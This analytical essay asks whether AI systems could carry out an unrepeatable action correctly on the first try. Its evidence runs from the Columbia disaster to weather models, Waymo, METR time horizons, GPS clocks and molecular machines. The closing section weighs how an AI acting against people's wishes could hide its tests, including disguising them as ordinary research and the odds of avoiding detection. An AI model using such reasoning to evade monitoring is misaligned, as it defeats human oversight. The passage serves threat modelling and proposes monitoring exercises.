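While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula fitted mainly to tests in which small projectiles hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the test projectiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which might have let hot gas reach the airframe. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tougher inner layer of the tiles. On 1 February Columbia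 broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

Crater's record of erring on the safe side was relevant, but the engineers had evidence of it only for small projectiles. A model's error can change direction as well as size outside the tested range, so Crater's result, far outside its data, justified neither alarm nor reassurance. The engineers needed another source of information, such as pictures of the wing.

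Crater also predicted damage to the wrong part of the shuttle. It was a formula for tiles, but the foam had broken a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. If the engineers had believed Crater, they would have recognized the danger but attributed it to damaged tiles. Sally Ride, a former astronaut on the investigation board, told a press conference that there had been very little discussion of the carbon panels, according to a transcript on SpaceRef. The board later found that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for assessing damage from debris.

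A physical test settled the question five months too late. On 7 July 2003 investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, reports that it punched a hole about 40 centimetres across and surprised the testers. Although the foam was light, at that speed it carried about 21 kilojoules of energy (½ × 0.76 × 237²), as much as a one-tonne car at 23 kilometres an hour. According to the board's findings, as published by Spaceflight Now, the panels resisted impacts much better than their specifications required. Meeting the specification therefore did not protect a panel against a piece of foam this large.

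Experience from earlier shuttle flights had made the risk from foam strikes seem smaller than it was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes how NASA's managers came to accept foam losses that violated the shuttle's design requirements, and to treat them as a maintenance matter. Before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle programme had flown 112 times without a fatal foam strike. By the rule of three, that record rules out only risks above about 2.7 percent per flight. It was much too short to show that foam was safe, even if the foam losses on every flight had been equally severe.

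The board found the same reliance on extrapolation in the shuttle's bolt catchers, which stop fragments when the booster rockets separate. Nobody had tested the version that flew, and NASA had certified it by extending an analysis of similar but not identical ones.

Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing during the flight, but shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. A stop condition written before launch could have removed the managers' discretion, for example by requiring photographs whenever a model predicted serious damage from debris outside its tested range. Taking the pictures would have been a small burden compared with losing the shuttle and its crew. NASA might not have been able to save the astronauts even if it had known about the hole, since a rescue would have required rushing to prepare a second shuttle and launching it with the same kind of foam on its tank.

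## What AI systems can predict and simulate today

Crater, the formula that misled engineers about Columbia's damage, was based on tests with small projectiles. AI systems that predict the weather or people's answers to a survey are far more elaborate, but are also built from past data. They are now often very accurate on familiar cases. Their usefulness in preparing for an unrepeatable action also depends on how much real data they needed and whether they still work on cases unlike any in that data.

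### Weather, and storms stronger than any in the data

A conventional weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and solves physical equations forward in time. A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere, predicts its state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a conventional model.

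Most learned weather models train on several decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by running a physical simulation and continually correcting it with observations. The learned models therefore depend on the same kind of simulator they compete with.

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned models with the conventional forecasts of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on the tropical cyclones of 2025. Each system produced 49 forecasts per storm. FGN, the better learned model, gave a higher probability to the storm's true position than ECMWF did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms scored. Both learned models underestimated the strongest winds, and the conventional forecasts came closer. An emergency planner using FGN would therefore have a better idea of where a storm was going but could underestimate the damage. The test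 included only storms that formed, so it could not measure false alarms.

These storms were new to the models, but similar ones had occurred during the training period. Results for unusual storms are less favourable. Pangu-Weather, an older learned model, predicted typhoon tracks better overall than conventional models between 2020 and 2024. It did worse than those models on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

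In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on global weather data from 1979 to 2015, after removing the quarter of the samples that contained the strongest tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 and above). They then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The model predicted ordinary weather and the storms' tracks about as well as a version trained on the full data set, but it underestimated the storms' strength. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm grows stronger, and in all of these storms it fell below 970 hectopascals. The model's typical forecasts barely went below 980. When Sun and colleagues started the model from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The forecast contained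 no sign that it was unreliable. Another version, trained on an equally small data set that kept all the strong storms, performed well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the failure.

Deleting the strong storms from only one ocean did less harm. A version trained without strong storms from the western Pacific matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 there, presumably because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because a different process drives them. FourCastNet could thus apply what it had learned to the same kind of event in a new place, but could not extrapolate from weaker events to stronger ones. The study tested only one model on one kind of weather, but Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same weakness because they train in similar ways.

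The flawed model looked so good on everyday weather that an average score would not have revealed the problem. This is worrying for someone planning an unrepeatable action.

### Antibiotics, where a wrong prediction costs little

Chemists can often check a prediction within days. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported training a neural network on laboratory tests of 2,335 compounds to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 other compounds, most of them drugs or drug candidates. Of the 99 top-ranked compounds that the team tested, 51 stopped the bacteria, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked. One of the 51, a former diabetes drug candidate called halicin, also cured infected mice.

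The team also searched a library of more than 100 million molecules for promising ones that did not resemble known antibiotics. These molecules were less like the network's training data. Of the 23 they tested, 8 worked against at least one species of bacteria. That is a success rate of 35 percent, compared with 52 percent in the earlier test, although the two tests were not identical.

The network narrows down the candidates, which are then tested by trial and error. A 35 percent success rate is excellent for this kind of search because each failure wastes only a little laboratory work, but it would be terrible for an action that someone could take only once.

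### Waymo's real and simulated miles

A self-driving car has to deal with both physics and people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation by 2021, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Waymo (2026) reported that by February 2026 it had driven nearly 200 million fully driverless miles, and billions more in virtual worlds.

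Engineers need the real miles to validate the simulator and to measure rare harms. American roads have about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars had driven 200 million miles without a death, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 1.5 per 100 million, so that record could not show that the cars had a lower death rate than human drivers.

Less serious crashes are more common, so driverless cars can be compared with human drivers on them sooner. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 found that its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

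In January 2026 a Waymo self-driving car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The second figure is simulated, since nobody can rerun the accident with a human driver.

Ordinary driving simulators are limited by what a company's own cars have recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator that generates matching camera and laser-sensor images. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it builds on Genie 3, a general world model already trained on a large and varied set of videos, so it can show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. This extra knowledge still comes from real recordings, which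 were made outside Waymo's fleet. Even if the simulator realistically depicts a car driving the wrong way, that car's simulated driver may not react as a real one would.

People are harder to simulate. Understanding AI reported that Waymo's cars struggled with police officers directing traffic, because a simulator would have to predict the officers' decisions as well as their movements. Waymo did not carry passengers on freeways at the time, but it began to in three metropolitan areas in late 2025.

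A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different kind of problem, which testing one car at one dead traffic light would not have revealed. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm. With lights out across much of the city, the cars sent so many requests at once that the replies came late, and cars blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo could change its software afterwards because a car can usually stop without doing much harm when its software is uncertain.

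### Simulating people from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of the study that produced the best-known simulated people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and asked it to answer as that person. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the simulations in the original version matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

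That number is less impressive than it sounds, because many people give the same answers. The revised study uses Claude Opus 5.5, and its results can be compared with simple guessing. The last column divides each score by 79.5 percent, the share of their own answers that people repeated after two weeks.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
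| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts such as age and race | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, using a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |

The interviews clearly helped, and full transcripts weren't necessary. When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 percent. One reason is that the interviews overlapped heavily with the survey. They stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten.

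The model was worse at predicting what people did with money. In games about sharing and trust, its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had both the interview and the survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Knowing a person's life story and opinions did not help the model predict their choices in these games. The simulated players' choices were also closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most.

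Across the five experiments, the simulations of group averages were good at ranking effects by size, but their estimates were typically about five times too large. A researcher could use the simulations to choose which experiment to run first, but not to decide how many participants to recruit.

The revised study also tests an objection from Peng and colleagues that simulations portray a generic person instead of the individual. The objection held when the model had only demographic facts. Its answers then matched those of a generic simulation with no personal information 75 percent of the time, and the actual person's answers 61 percent of the time. When the model had the interview and survey answers, its agreement with the person rose to 73 percent and its agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 percent.

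In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* a language model called Centaur, which they had adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained it on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure. But predicting the next choice in a familiar kind of experiment is easier than behaving like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven.

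None of these tests measured how well AI can predict what one particular person would do in an unfamiliar crisis. The money games come closest because the choices had consequences, and in those games the personal information did not improve the predictions. An enemy leader is also unlikely to give an honest two-hour interview, so a language model playing that leader in a wargame has even less information.

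### How often the first attempt succeeds

AI systems also act, and METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task they can complete. It takes about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. If a person needs time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

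1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon, and *β* shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is always shorter, and often much shorter.

| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Just over 1 hour | METR |

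The figures for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* imply a *β* of about 0.58. A curve with that *β* would put the model's 90 percent horizon at about 7 minutes and its 99 percent horizon at about 7 seconds. The 99 percent figure is not a serious estimate, because the curve fits very short tasks poorly, but it shows that a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to which tasks a model is nearly certain to complete.

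The real gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is probably smaller than the table shows. AI systems sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, which flattens METR's curve. With other reasonable curves, the 50 percent horizons of recent systems fall by up to 35 percent and the 80 percent horizons rise by up to 100 percent. Even with both corrections applied in full, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon would still be three or four times as long as its 80 percent horizon.

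The estimates are also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon as 5 to 66 hours. Few of the test tasks are still hard enough for newer systems to fail, and METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

A system that succeeds half the time can be very useful if someone can check the result and try again. The chance of at least one success rises from 50 percent with one attempt to 97 percent with five independent attempts (1 − 0.5^5). If an operation has ten independent steps that each work 80 percent of the time, all ten will work only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). For a 90 percent chance overall, each step has to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

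Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data for 95 or 99 percent reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have. That is plausible, but a planner also needs to know how reliable the system is on the day of the action. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

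An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks the system can do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An unrepeatable action could belong to any of these groups. If planners can find out which group it belongs to by testing the system on a close copy of the action, they will learn much more than they would from the average.

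AI systems seem to perform worse at work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate that their AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on internal tasks that take people about 9 and 16 minutes, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Part of the difference arises because task length is measured by how long people take, and employees who know a project finish sooner than the outsiders METR hires.

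METR's tasks also allow for mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that very few of them are "punishing". A system fixing a program can run it and correct errors many times before submitting the result. METR counts this as one successful attempt, though it may contain dozens of small failures. Someone who can act only once has to avoid every failure that cannot be corrected.

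## Whether better simulation could let an AI succeed on the first attempt

Present-day AI systems are too unreliable to carry out a long action that they can attempt only once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a far more intelligent system to do much better, though they warn in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a system would probably kill everyone. They explain why it would need few experiments on a page of the book's website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

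They accept that faster thinking has limits. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes 1 hour 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The hour in the shop stands for waiting while experiments run. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever planner can shorten that hour too, in several ways:

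- notice that existing observations already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is just as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests at the same time
- combine several tests into one and untangle the results by calculation
- build equipment that does experiments faster
- take the ten best guesses and build something that works whichever is true

Reusing old observations and building for every guess can remove the need for an experiment. The other methods only make experiments quicker or more informative. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, the majority of 25 independent tests will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if all 25 share a flaw, running more of them won't correct it.

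Building for every guess has a similar weakness. If the ten guesses together have a 95 percent chance of including the truth, the device still fails one time in twenty, and the planner may have misjudged the 95 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million below its expected cost of $3 billion. Scientists did most of the mapping in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can speed up measurement, but the scientists still had to measure the genome rather than deduce it.

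### Space probes and Einstein

Programmers constantly release software that doesn't quite work and then fix it, because software is easy to change. Engineers can't do that with a space probe, so they spend much longer getting it right before launch. They also give it general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth, so they can run new experiments they think of later. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that people rely more on thought when experiments are expensive.

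People do put in more effort, but probes still fail, as Schiaparelli did on Mars. Steven Adler's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that they themselves use space probes to show how hard it is to succeed on the first try. The two uses are compatible if a superhuman AI would avoid the mistakes that people make. But the probes are not evidence that it would, and the remote-controlled instruments are there partly so that people can keep experimenting after launch.

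Albert Einstein is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. His general theory of relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need this confirmation, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. This is persuasive because Einstein's theory had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to fit Mercury.

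Other predictions took much longer to confirm. Kaiser (2026) recounts in *Secret Clocks*, a history of relativity in satellite navigation, that Einstein predicted in 1905 that moving clocks run slow, but physicists had no compelling evidence until about 1938. The first widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect on light and clocks came in 1959–60, from a 22-metre tower at Harvard. In both cases the theory was right decades before anyone could check it.

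Yudkowsky and Soares say the eclipse test came eight years after Einstein's theory, but he completed the theory in 1915, about four years before the test. Eight years is correct if they count from 1911, when he published an early prediction of about half the correct bending of light. He corrected it by further thought before any eclipse had tested it, which supports their argument. But anyone who had acted on the 1911 figure would have been wrong by a factor of two, and even Einstein had not yet noticed the error.

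People also remember the example because the theory turned out to be right. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age rested on the best physics of his time too, but it was wrong. General relativity is a universal law with very few unknown quantities, whereas someone planning an invasion needs particular facts, such as where the defenders are.

### What happened with the GPS clocks

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the engineers who built the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not, but the real arrangement was different and more informative.

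A GPS receiver works out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Relativity affects the satellites' clocks in two ways. Their speed slows them down, but they are in weaker gravity than clocks on the ground, which speeds them up by more. Overall they gain about 445 parts in a trillion. Without a correction, the error in a measured distance would grow each day by

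445 × 10⁻¹² × 86,400 seconds × 300,000 km per second ≈ 11.5 km

The first satellite built for the programme, NTS-2, was launched in June 1977. *Initial Results of the NAVSTAR GPS NTS-2 Satellite* (Buisson, Easton and McCaskill, 1978) reports that the satellite carried two caesium atomic clocks but used one at a time, and that neither was a special "Einstein clock". Instead, engineers could switch on a device that changed the clock's output by the amount relativity predicted.

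They had good reason to wait before using the correction. Ashby (2003) recalls in *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (chapter "Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks") that people were unsure of the size and direction of the effect, and some doubted it was real. A permanent correction in the wrong direction would have doubled the error.

Buisson and colleagues started the first caesium clock on 9 July and applied the correction on 3 August. Ashby's chapter likewise says the clock ran for about 20 days without the correction. Kaiser gives 200 days, which is probably a slip. The clock gained 442.5 parts in a trillion, within about 1 percent of the prediction.

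This history supports the claim that a design can work whichever of two theories is true. But this design worked because the engineers could postpone their choice until they had measured the clock in orbit, and a plan that must succeed immediately doesn't allow that delay. The switch also covered only the possibilities somebody had thought of. If the clock had gained half the predicted amount, neither setting would have been right.

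People who knew the correct theory still misapplied it. Some engineers counted the same effect twice. In 1977 Jeffrey Cohen and Harry Moses, two physicists outside the GPS programme, calculated that the Earth's rotation could put a network of orbiting clocks out of step by 9 microseconds, 3,000 times the error GPS could tolerate. Consultants to the programme disagreed, and the dispute continued into the mid-1980s even though both sides accepted Einstein's theory.

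Smaller mistakes lasted longer. The correction engineers set before launch left out part of the effect of the Earth's rotation, and managers took eight years to change the specification after they learned of the omission. A programming error in one batch of receiver chips disabled the relativity correction. Because the rates of rubidium clocks can jump unpredictably during launch, engineers have generally stopped setting a correction for them in advance and instead measure each clock in orbit.

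A superhuman AI might make none of these mistakes, but it could not calculate the jump in a rubidium clock without knowing a great deal about that clock and its launch.

### Does a simulator need the answers first?

Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, disputes that an AI could become superhuman at practical tasks by practising in simulation, as programs did at chess and Go. One of his readers had argued that the real world is like chess with many more possible moves, because the laws of physics are also fixed rules.

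Lee replies that a program that wins at chess has won the real game, while one that launches a simulated rocket has solved a different and probably easier problem. Nobody can simulate every atom of a rocket, so programmers must decide what to leave out. To decide well, they need to know how real rockets fail. Fuel may slosh in its tank and push the rocket off course, or somebody may order a part that can't withstand the temperature. Lee argues that programmers who understood a failure well enough to include it in the simulation could probably avoid it in the real rocket.

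Lee's objection goes too far for some failures. A simulation of fluids in a moving tank can produce sloshing even if its programmer never thought of it, because sloshing follows from the program's equations. The objection is much stronger for failures that involve something the simulator does not represent, such as a supplier sending the wrong component.

Lee's other example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An AI would have the difficult task of simulating millions of people, and it would also need to know how many troops Taiwan has and where, whether its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is, and whether the American public would support intervention. Nobody can derive these facts from physics, and China cannot stage practice invasions to collect data. Lee accepts that AI could greatly improve wargames, but he doubts that practice against itself in an inaccurate simulation could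 take an AI far beyond human ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a planner might get much of the data it needs from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and public records rather than from practice invasions. Lee's argument therefore shows that an AI needs real data, but not that the data must come from attempting the action itself.

### Knowing the equations without being able to solve them

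A different objection, from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is that an AI can look up all the physical laws that matter for everyday technology but may lack the computing power to apply them accurately.

The example comes from titotal's own field. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines such things as the colour of an LED. In principle, physicists can calculate it from one equation. But every electron affects every other, so an exact description has to cover all their possible positions together. With only ten points along each of three dimensions, describing 28 electrons takes

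10^(3 × 28) = 10^84 numbers

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time for a common cheap one grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one with the fourth power. Suppose they take 1 minute and 100 minutes for 100 electrons on the same supercomputer:

| Electrons | Cheap approximation | More accurate approximation |
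|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

A computer 10,000 times as fast would let the more accurate method handle only ten times as many electrons, and the answer still would not be exact. In a comparison that titotal cites, one of the best practical methods was 8 percent off for diamond, a very simple crystal. Small errors like these can add up when one uncertain calculation supplies the input for the next.

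More computing power also cannot supply facts about a particular object. The band gap of a real block of silicon, for example, depends on which impurities it contains. Or suppose somebody's password is the name of their first cat, which a stranger named twenty years ago. An AI could guess common cat names, but without a written record it could not work out the right one by thinking about the owner.

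An AI might still find better approximations. We can't infer how much computation a good enough solution needs from how much an exact one needs, and decades without a fast, accurate method are only weak evidence that none exists. An AI may also not need a method that works for every material, because it can look for materials whose behaviour is easy to calculate and build with those.

### The dispute over molecular machines

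Most of the debate about these points concerns molecular machines, devices that would build things by placing molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superhuman AI could design self-replicating machines that work with hardly any laboratory trials. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal reviews the research on one proposed type and its technical obstacles, but does not claim to refute the broader case that AI is dangerous.

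Both sides appeal to protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and many people once thought predicting the shape by computer was hopeless. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. Yudkowsky's supporters conclude that a problem can look impossible just because nobody has found the right method.

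Sceptics answer that AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No similar collection exists for artificial molecular machines, because nobody has built them. An AI could generate training examples by simulation, but accurate simulations of the important reactions are too slow, and faster methods may give wrong results. Standard versions of the fast approximation, for instance, misjudge the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which could matter a great deal in a machine with molecular moving parts. An AI could check the fast method against the accurate one on small pieces, but this would miss any effect that appears only in larger assemblies.

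The best reply is that good design can reduce how much a planner needs to predict. Engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them, and they still make structures stronger than they expect to need. The flow inside a water pipe is turbulent and unpredictable in detail, but the tap works every time because the water supply doesn't depend on those details. A planner who knows little about some molecules could similarly choose rigid parts, wide safety margins and several versions of each doubtful component.

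However, people learned which designs are robust largely through experience. Builders saw bridges fall, and engineers did a great deal of laboratory work before they could make reliable transistors. A safety factor of three is enough only if the error is less than threefold, and nobody knows how large the errors are for a new kind of machine. Designing molecular machines would therefore probably require measurements of the particular molecules used. It is much harder to say whether that would mean a few well-chosen experiments or years of work.

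### Limits that more intelligence does not remove

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits even a planner with unlimited intelligence, because nobody can measure the starting conditions perfectly.

If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Another ten days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather, where they write that detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

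Averages in a chaotic system often remain predictable, so a planner can still know what June weather is usually like. In more complicated kinds of chaos, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They present this as a judgement, since researchers do not know how much tiny disturbances in neurons affect what people do.

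Chaos limits how far ahead a system can be forecast, but this is a problem only for plans that depend on a longer forecast. General Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day and went ahead on 6 June 1944 on the basis of a short-range forecast. He did not need to predict that day's weather a month in advance.

### Illustration: four things to get right

Some invented numbers show why better physics may add little. Suppose an unrepeatable plan succeeds only if the planner gets the physics right (probability 0.95), the hidden facts right (0.9), the opponents' reactions right (0.7) and the execution right (0.9). If these are independent, the chance of success is

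0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.54

| What becomes perfect | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Physics | 57% |
| Hidden facts | 60% |
| Execution | 60% |
| Opponents' reactions | 77% |

A perfect physics simulator raises the chance by only 3 percentage points. The factors may not be independent, though, because a planner who has the hidden facts right will probably predict the opponents better too. The overall chance would then be somewhat higher than 54 percent.

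Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that the table holds the plan fixed. A better planner would look for a plan with different numbers. It might prefer one that uses less familiar physics, with a probability of 0.9, but gives opponents little opportunity to react, so that this factor rises to 0.95. If hidden facts and execution are each 0.97 because the plan depends on fewer people, the chance of success becomes

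0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

This is a good reply, and it means that multiplying the probabilities for one plan doesn't set an upper limit on an AI's chances. But a planner that searches many plans tends to pick one whose chances it has overestimated, much as robot training exploits errors in a simulator. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true chance of 54 percent, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking plan will typically seem to have a chance of about 86 percent, purely because of error. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it will seem to have a chance of about 60 percent. A wider search therefore needs more accurate estimates, which the planner has to check against real-world evidence.

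### What would settle the disagreement

Whether an AI could succeed on the first attempt depends in large part on how much of what it needs to know can be inferred from existing data. Many weak clues can add up to strong evidence. A hundred independent clues that each favour the truth by 1.1 to 1 give combined odds of nearly 14,000 to 1 (1.1^100), and an AI might combine far more clues than any person could. But if two possibilities predict exactly the same existing data, each clue has odds of 1 to 1, and even a million of them would not help the AI choose between the two. It would need a new measurement, as with the heavy block and the rough table.

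Researchers could test this by giving an AI everything published before a certain date and asking it to predict later measurements of a kind nobody had made by then. The results would favour Yudkowsky and Soares if the predictions kept improving as the AI thought for longer, and Lee and titotal if they stopped improving until it received new measurements. The AI weather model underestimated every storm stronger than those in its training data, which gives the sceptics some support, but it could not look for new evidence or reason about physics as a more general system might.

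Success on the first attempt also depends on whether a planner can find actions that work regardless of what it doesn't know. The GPS switch suggests that this is sometimes possible, and safety margins suggest that it is common in familiar engineering. A fair test would have an AI design many new kinds of machine, record its predicted chance of success for each, and let engineers build each one once without revisions. If machines given a 95 percent chance worked about 95 percent of the time, that would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares. Frequent failures from causes the AI hadn't listed would support the sceptics. For plans against people, the test would need opponents who were free to do something unexpected.

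The answer also depends on whether the planner can run small tests first. An AI that helps engineers land a spacecraft can test openly and measure whatever it cannot calculate, which removes much of the dispute. An AI that acts against people's wishes would have to hide its tests. titotal argues that each test takes time and gives people a chance to notice, so monitoring for such experiments could be a valuable protection.

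If each test has a 1 percent chance of discovery, an AI can run 100 of them undetected only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If the chance is 0.1 percent, that rises to about 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever AI to need fewer tests and to learn more from each, and a test that looks like ordinary research might attract no attention. Authorised exercises could measure the chance of discovery by having one team run disguised experiments while another tries to find them. If the second team caught most of them early, an AI would have to rely much more on simulation alone to get its first attempt right.
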